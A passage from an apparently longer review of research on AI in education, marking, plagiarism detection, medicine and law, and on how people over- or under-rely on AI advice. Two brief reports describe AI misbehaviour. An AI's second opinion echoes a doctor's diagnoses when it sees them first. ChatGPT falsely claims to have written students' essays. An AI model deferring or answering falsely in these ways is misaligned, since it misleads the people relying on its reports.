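Three larger trials reported in 2026 had different results. The most favourable is Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about half their lessons over eight weeks. The teachers set the objectives, wrote opening prompts, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

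Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. During existing remedial maths sessions, some year groups used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. These groups' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Students included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning in 14.5% of their messages.

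The third trial found a large loss in grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 0.29, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes also fell sharply.

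The assistant is unlikely to have caused this by giving students bad help, because few of them used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If it had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. A loss that size would move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class.

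Access might have affected the other students, for example if they took it as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. The instructors who received the assistant might also have happened to grade more strictly or run their courses differently, which random assignment of only 30 people can't rule out. The instructors set the grades and knew whether their classes had the assistant. The 0.37 is therefore weak evidence about how AI tutoring affects learning.

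| Trial | Who decided when to use AI | Did it give answers? | Measure of learning | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Students, during set practice | Yes | Exam straight afterwards | about −0.2 |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Students, during set practice | No | Exam straight afterwards | about 0 |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers | Rarely | Independent test after the trial | +0.26 |
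| Tennessee | Students, during set practice | No | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland | Students, at any time | Usually | Course grades | −0.37 |

### What made the difference

The trials differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, but teachers seem to matter a good deal. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours Google requested, because their teachers built lessons around it. In Tennessee, students had to attend the sessions but could choose whether to ask for help. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a gain, of 0.32 standard deviations, from AI tools that instructors designed. Most of its assessments were supervised pen-and-paper exams, so students couldn't use AI to raise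 their scores.

Part of the gain in Sierra Leone may have come from the lessons rather than from Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only one group had to teach lessons that combined pair work and discussion with AI. Google calls the programme an integrated approach and gives the teachers much of the credit. Comparing these classes with others that followed the same lesson plan but used a textbook instead of Gemini would show how much Gemini added.

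The gain also went mostly to students who were already good at maths. By Google's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below average gained about 0.06. Perhaps a student has to understand a topic fairly well to ask a useful question about it. If so, AI tutors will help least in the remedial classes where schools most want cheap tutoring.

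Withholding answers helped in Turkey, the only one of these trials that randomly varied it. But it didn't produce large gains in Tennessee, and in other experiments students learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit among university students preparing for an exam, mainly from unrestricted access.

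These results may differ because the students needed different things when they turned to the AI. The undergraduates lacked information, which a chatbot can explain. The Turkish students had just heard their teacher's explanation and needed practice, but GPT Base did the practice for them. If so, the same chatbot could help a student when a topic is new but hold her back once she is doing the exercises.

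Researchers can also get different answers depending on when they measure learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right, but found only marginal evidence of gains on a later test. A company that reports how many problems students solve while using its tutor is measuring something closer to the practice scores in Turkey, which rose for both groups that had AI.

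### Teachers who delegate their preparation

Teachers can also hand over work they would have done better themselves. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes an experiment by Alp Sungu and colleagues in a chain of private schools in Turkey. The researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant customised to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, these teachers used it mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students rated the classes as less enjoyable, interesting and important than the other teachers' students did.

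Average scores on external exams did not change, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the experiment. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it without editing it. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the material, so they can't say how good it was. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the experiment tests the effect of offering this particular assistant, not the effect of teaching with AI rather than without it.

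### Marking essays

Markers often disagree about the same essay, so a test of AI marking needs to allow for how much people differ. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite research on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together.)

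Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. At Cambridge, the best model's ranking correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking, well within the range for two human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan, the highest correlation was 0.43, and each model placed only 34% to 37% of assignments in the same degree class as the human marker. A university that adopted AI marking because of the Cambridge result could therefore be making a serious mistake.

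All three models pulled marks towards the middle, so the errors were largest for students who might fail and those who had done exceptionally well. The models' combined mark was on average 11.6 points too high for assignments that human markers had put below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those awarded a First (70 or more). A ten-point gap between two assignments shrank to about three points.

Some of this gap would also appear between two human markers. Suppose the average mark is 64, and two markers' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. An essay that one marker gives 74 will get 70 from the other on average, because a high mark partly reflects a generous marker. Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment, so they couldn't subtract this effect. But four points is much less than 11.9, so the models probably do undervalue the best work.

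Giving the models the university's full marking criteria did not make any of them more accurate, and neither did telling them not to bunch their marks. Averaging the three models' marks did no better than using the best model alone, because the models tended to err in the same direction. All three did so on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

The models' marks were also associated with more surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. They were associated with 20 of the 33 features measured, while the human marks were associated with five. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two freely available models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing, but did not do so in mathematics, where they gave nearly every answer close to full marks. A student with a strong argument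 and awkward English could lose marks for the English even if the teacher had decided not to assess it.

AI marking looks better where the questions have definite answers. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's total scores on 20 handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marker's. The AI's scores were also 0.68 marks higher on average. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of difference, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves the correlation unchanged.

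A constant error like that is fairly easy to correct. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks, its average error fell from 7.4 to 6.7. But the correction differs from one setting to another. Their models marked too low on average, whereas ChatGPT usually marked too high in a test of 50 bioscience essays described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. One essay's AI and human marks in that test were 40 points apart. A university would have to work out the correction from its own students' work and repeat this whenever the model changed.

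Universities often plan to have a teacher review the AI's suggested mark, but this may help less than it seems to. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 74 and sees a suggested mark of 62. If she moves halfway towards it, roughly as the pathologists did with AI estimates of tumour cells, she will award 68 and the student will miss a First. Because she changed the suggested mark, this would count as successful oversight in a record of how often staff overrule the AI. She could avoid the problem by choosing her own mark before seeing the AI's, but then the AI would save her no time.

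A university also cannot easily pick out the essays that most need a second look. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that sending work to a person when AI markers disagree is effective and takes few resources for structured problems with a single right answer. For work that calls for an overall judgement, this method is little better than choosing at random. The results from the three universities are consistent with this, since the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

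### Accusing students of using AI

Some institutions also let software judge whether a student wrote her own essay. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model produced a text, often from how predictable the wording is. In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that several detectors wrongly labelled many essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but made few such errors with essays by US schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and phrases, which makes their text more predictable. Those detectors are now old, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to the products of late 2026. But any detector that relies on predictable wording may still mislabel plain English as AI-generated.

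An AI detector that rarely flags human writing can still accuse many honest students. If 500 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of those and flags 1% of the rest would correctly flag 400 essays and wrongly flag 95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Student's own work | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 495 | 9,505 | 10,000 |

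Of the 495 students the detector flags, 95 are honest. A disciplinary panel that treated "only 1% false positives" as 99% certainty of guilt would be wrong in about 19% of these cases.

As with medical alerts, this share depends on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, only about 1% of those accused would be innocent. The real proportion of AI-written essays is hard to know, partly because "AI-written" has no sharp boundary. In a survey that Corsi and colleagues cite, 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, which could mean anything from checking an essay plan to submitting an essay that AI wrote. A panel can't learn from a detector which of these a student did, or whether her course allowed it.

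The 1% is also an average. If the detector wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 honest essays by non-native speakers and 45 of the 8,500 by native speakers, a non-native speaker would be more than nine times as likely to face a false accusation.

The risk of a false flag builds up over a degree, as the risk of a false citation does over a legal brief, but false flags probably fall repeatedly on the same students. A student whose plain style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. A panel might then take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though the student's style caused both.

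In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' assignments into ChatGPT, rather than a detector, and asked whether it had written them. He withheld grades when it replied that it had, although ChatGPT had no way to identify text it had written. The lawyer Steven Schwartz made much the same mistake that spring when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. Some of the students offered time-stamped draft histories as evidence that they had done the work, and the university later cleared several of them.

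The draft histories were better evidence than ChatGPT's answer because they recorded how the students had written the work. But a student who wrote in one sitting or by hand may have no such record and would have to prove her innocence another way. A teacher who asks her to explain her argument in person can learn whether she understands it, which a detector doesn't measure even when it correctly identifies the author.

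## When do people trust AI too little?

Underreliance is easy to overlook. When a doctor rejects a correct suggestion from an AI system, the patient's record shows an ordinary misdiagnosis, and probably nobody counts the suggestion as a missed chance. If she accepts a wrong one, investigators can in principle trace the mistake to it. Yet underreliance can do more harm than overreliance when the system is usually right. In the lung pathology trial, for example, pathologists kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice far more often than they gave up a right one for wrong advice.

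### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Their bonus depended on accuracy, so this reluctance cost them money.

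Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They relied more on the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Their preference for it also weakened when the alternative was their own judgement rather than a stranger's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An experienced doctor who has caught a system in an error, and who already has her own diagnosis, is therefore likely to be averse to its advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that aversion appears in 75%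 of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how often an expert rejects good advice.

People sometimes keep relying on AI after seeing it make errors. The students in Jones's experiment mostly followed a chatbot that had just misled them four times. The chatbot gave arguments for its answers, whereas Dietvorst's model only produced numbers. The students also had little knowledge to rely on instead.

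### Doctors who scored below their own assistant

The best-known evidence that doctors get too little out of AI is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

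Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the result still matters to the argument about supervision. It doesn't establish that the doctors rejected good advice, because the researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own. Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%. GPT-4's score also came from only three runs through the six cases, and its 16-percentage-point lead over the doctors without AI had a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

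A follow-up with the same cases suggests that a large part of the problem was how doctors and the model exchanged information. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after forming their own. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly better than the doctors who used it.

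Doctors scored 75% without AI, based on the first answers of the group that later saw the AI's analysis. After these doctors consulted the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group worked without AI throughout, and some doctors might have improved their answers just by reviewing them.

The AI could also defer to the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI second opinion may therefore just repeat the doctor's view if the doctor enters it first.

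In a larger study of harder decisions, an AI system scored well above the doctors using it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians in China write treatment plans with no help, with a reference tool, and with the AI system. The plans scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with the reference tool and 66 with the AI. The system's own plans were shorter and scored about 19 points higher than those of the doctors using it. The score measured how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan covered, so it doesn't show that patients would have lived longer. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the system.

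Doctors don't always worsen the AI's performance, though. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review that pools earlier trials, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude only that doctors with AI did not universally outperform AI alone, and they call the evidence preliminary.

### Ignored alerts in Kenyan clinics

Written cases can't show whether patients suffer when clinicians ignore an AI system. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant read an officer's notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a critical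 concern. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of doctors then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because a patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halved failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Their central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. An effect of that size would prevent many failures across millions of visits, but this trial can't establish that it exists.

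The officers' responses to the alerts are clearer evidence of underreliance. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. They therefore ignored at least 150 sound recommendations, even if the 232 included all 82 of the less sound ones. The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified, but that number includes decisions to follow the advice as well as to ignore it.

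Ignored advice may be one reason the assistant didn't measurably reduce treatment failures. Another is that about 98% of patients had no treatment failure, which left little to improve. The assistant never treated anyone by itself, so the trial can't show whether it would have done better than the officers. The assistant cost about four US cents per patient to run, not counting installation and support, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower.

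### When combining people and AI helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result in standard deviations:

effect = (average with both − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A firm that knew which was better would on average have got better results by using only that one.

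The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

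They illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. If people and the AI made errors independently, they would disagree on about 48% of reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people would have had to settle about 60% of the disagreements correctly, so they would have done better by always siding with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people were more accurate than the AI, and people with the AI were more accurate than either alone.

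| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Same cases, AI's analysis first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Lung cancer plans, score out of 100 | 53 | 66 | about 85 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 90% | 73% |

The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when they had to choose among set options (by 0.27) and seemed to improve it when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (by 0.19, which could be chance). The researchers divided the work between people and AI in advance in only three of the experiments. Those combinations did better on average than either people or AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

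The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly tested older systems. The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on hindsight. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its AI are more accurate can't simply choose the better one, and having them work together may protect it from relying on the less accurate one.

Emanuel and three co-authors apply the finding to medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that in tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even those who use AI. According to Medical Economics, they expect that having doctors supervise an AI system to fix its mistakes would usually worsen its results. In one study they cite, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of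 cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors.

That study, like nearly all the evidence in the essay, relied on simulated patients, and epocrates points out that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Bean's experiment showed that a model can do well on a written case but fail when ordinary people have to describe their own symptoms. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji sees another reason for caution in medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the assistant improved the officers' notes and treatment plans but did not measurably improve patients' outcomes.

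The case for removing the doctor also rests on experiments in which a person made the final decision on every answer. A doctor who saw only the cases where the AI had low confidence would have fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

### What counts as right in law

All these comparisons assume there is a correct answer. In law, people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what a correct decision is.

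In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented war crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision favoured upholding or reversing his conviction. GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier decision and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the reverse. When the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier decision favoured upholding his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. Law students decided much as GPT-4o did. The earlier decision was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from it had not necessarily broken any rule.

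*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then used a more ordinary case, in which a woman injured in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harms. Nebraska law allowed her to recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped the amount at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the original researchers took to be the state where both people lived.

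GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. The 61 federal judges chose it 52% of the time. If the expected answers were right, many of the judges made an error worth half a million dollars to one side or the other. Some judges seem to have misread where the plaintiff lived. On this reading, a legal system that doesn't use such models allows a great deal of avoidable injustice, because the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

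Alternatively, many of the judges may have been legitimately exercising discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since it tells judges to weigh several connections to each state. The judges also chose Kansas law, with its cap, less often than expected (31% of the time instead of 46%), perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules, might see this as good judging.

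The Wyoming cases help separate the two readings because the rule there leaves little room for discretion. With each version of the case weighted equally, the judges chose the expected law about 45% of the time under South Dakota's standard and 77% under Wyoming's rule. Discretion could explain much of the gap between judges and models, but it doesn't easily explain why judges departed from a clear rule almost a quarter of the time. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks. These percentages are also rough, since there were only about eight judges per version.

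A judge who departs from a rule should state the reason, even if it is a good one. Most of the judges' written opinions didn't mention the cap's effect on the plaintiff, so a losing party could not have challenged that reasoning on appeal. By contrast, the Kansas Supreme Court openly struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019.

The models' consistency doesn't prove good judgement either. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. A court that used it would have ruled consistently but got every Wyoming case wrong. The experiments also didn't offer the judges any AI advice, so they can't show that judges rely on it too little. They do show that measuring such underreliance requires first deciding what counts as a correct ruling.

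### When fuller delegation is defensible

The case for letting an AI system decide without a person reviewing each answer is strongest when the organisation can measure the results. A laboratory can often compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy. A lender can see which borrowers default, but it can't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

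The measurements should come from the population and kind of work for which the AI will be used. At one university, AI marking ranked essays about as well as a second marker, but it did much worse at another. Evidence from the right population can also justify delegating part of a job. In the lung pathology trial, the system made no errors on the 416 cases where its confidence was highest, though an error rate of up to about 0.7% could still have gone unnoticed in a sample of that size. The researchers also chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so a hospital would need to test it on new cases before leaving those diagnoses to the system.

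If an AI system's work can be checked easily and reliably, people can rely on it without a long record of success, as they did when the Lean community certified the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A firm can let a system write code for a task if automatic tests cover everything the code must do, though they seldom do.

Delegation is also safer when people can undo mistakes. Someone can forward a customer's complaint that a system sent to the wrong department, but no one can reverse an unnecessary operation. Even a reversible mistake can become very expensive if the system repeats it before anyone notices, as happened when Zillow bought thousands of homes based on its price forecasts. A firm can limit that loss by delegating a few decisions first and waiting for the results before delegating more.

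Counting errors isn't enough to show that a person's review does more harm than good. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects some but introduces others, leaving 65. The review is still well worth keeping if five of the AI's 50 errors would have been fatal and none of the 65 are.

### Who should decide

Some people would keep a human in charge even if an AI system were more accurate. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. This is a weak argument about accuracy, because patients may feel safer with a doctor who is more likely to be wrong. But it also raises questions of consent and responsibility,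 since patients can refuse a treatment that would help them and may reasonably want it to come from someone who can explain it and answer for it.

Legitimacy is also at issue in courts. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine as a judge without the kind of influence over it that they now have through judicial appointments. A losing party might accept that the machine applied the law correctly and still object that no person with authority over her had considered her case.

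Many decisions also depend on what people value. An AI system may give the best available forecast of how long a patient would live with either surgery or radiotherapy, but the forecast can't tell her whether a longer life with a permanent disability is better for her than a shorter life without one. She can rely on the forecast and still make the choice herself.

Human control still has disadvantages. If a hospital keeps doctors in charge of a task although its own figures show that patients would do better with the AI alone, it should tell the patients, because they are the ones who do worse.

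## Which safeguards make reliance match reliability?

A safeguard that only makes people more suspicious of AI will help them catch errors but also lead them to reject right answers. The professional in the earlier example accepted 76 of 80 right answers and 15 of 20 wrong ones. If a general warning had made her reject a fifth of the answers she accepted, she would have caught three more errors and rejected about 15 more right answers. A good safeguard lowers overreliance without raising underreliance, so it must help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

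### Warnings about particular answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

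In the trial's registered plan, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating is the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red when the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange when it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Averaging can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80%, two models are 95% confident in a wrong recommendation, and the third has noticed the error and is 55% confident. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange, as it would be if all three were 95% confident.

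The 7.6-point gain covers sound and flawed advice together, so it doesn't show how the warning affected underreliance. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But scores could also have risen by 20 points on the flawed cases and fallen by about five on the sound ones, if an orange light made physicians doubt good advice. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so either could account for most of the gain.

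The light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models were checking mistakes that none of them had made. In a hospital, ChatGPT would make the mistakes itself, and GPT-5.1 might well repeat a mistake when asked to check it. The models from other companies would help only partly, since different models often give the same wrong answer.

A warning light that misses most of an AI system's errors could be worse than no light, because people may check less carefully when it isn't red. Suppose doctors catch 40% of errors without a light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors it marks red and 20% of the rest. If it marks 60 of 100 errors red, they catch 56. If it marks only 20, they catch 32, which is fewer than they would have caught without it. With these numbers, the light has to flag more than a third of the errors to help. A hospital could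 check this by testing the light on mistakes the system has made.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions on people using AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

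When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People with no AI chose it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw wrong advice immediately.

Across all questions, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (57% with forcing, 56% without). Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that when it was right, people succeeded about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the forcing designs lowered overreliance partly by raising underreliance, and they would improve accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If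 following a wrong suggestion did ten times as much harm as missing a right one, though, forcing would be worthwhile even with an AI that was wrong only 3% of the time.

The three forcing designs in the experiment didn't differ significantly from each other, so the results don't show that deciding first is the best one. Deciding first also didn't measurably help the doctors in Everett's trial. But it does leave a record of the doctor's unaided answer, so a hospital can count how often the AI led a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one. The AI shouldn't see the doctor's answer first, because it may repeat it.

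Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people wanted to use the forcing and immediate designs often (3.62 and 3.78 on a five-point scale), although the study is often cited for showing that people dislike being made to think. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

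The time lost is easier to estimate. A 30-second wait on each of 60 drafts would take half an hour of a doctor's day, and if her manager doesn't allow for that, she will probably find a way to avoid the wait.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove.

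### Explanations, sources and expressions of doubt

Explanations are the most common safeguard, since language models provide them without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations work. They gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

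| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Sources without an explanation lowered both overreliance and underreliance, which few safeguards do.

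The best display still depends on how accurate the system is. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were most accurate with sources alone (about 53%). If the same rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would reach 74% accuracy with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. A firm with an accurate system might keep the explanations, unless an undetected error would be very damaging.

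Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who were offered sources and ignored them. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. They still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Everyday sources are often worse, as the EBU and BBC found with news assistants. Some of Kim's participants also said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, but links are a poor reason to believe an answer if nobody opens them.

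People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users. That seems worth trying, but the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is also unclear how many right answers people would reject because of a harmless slip.

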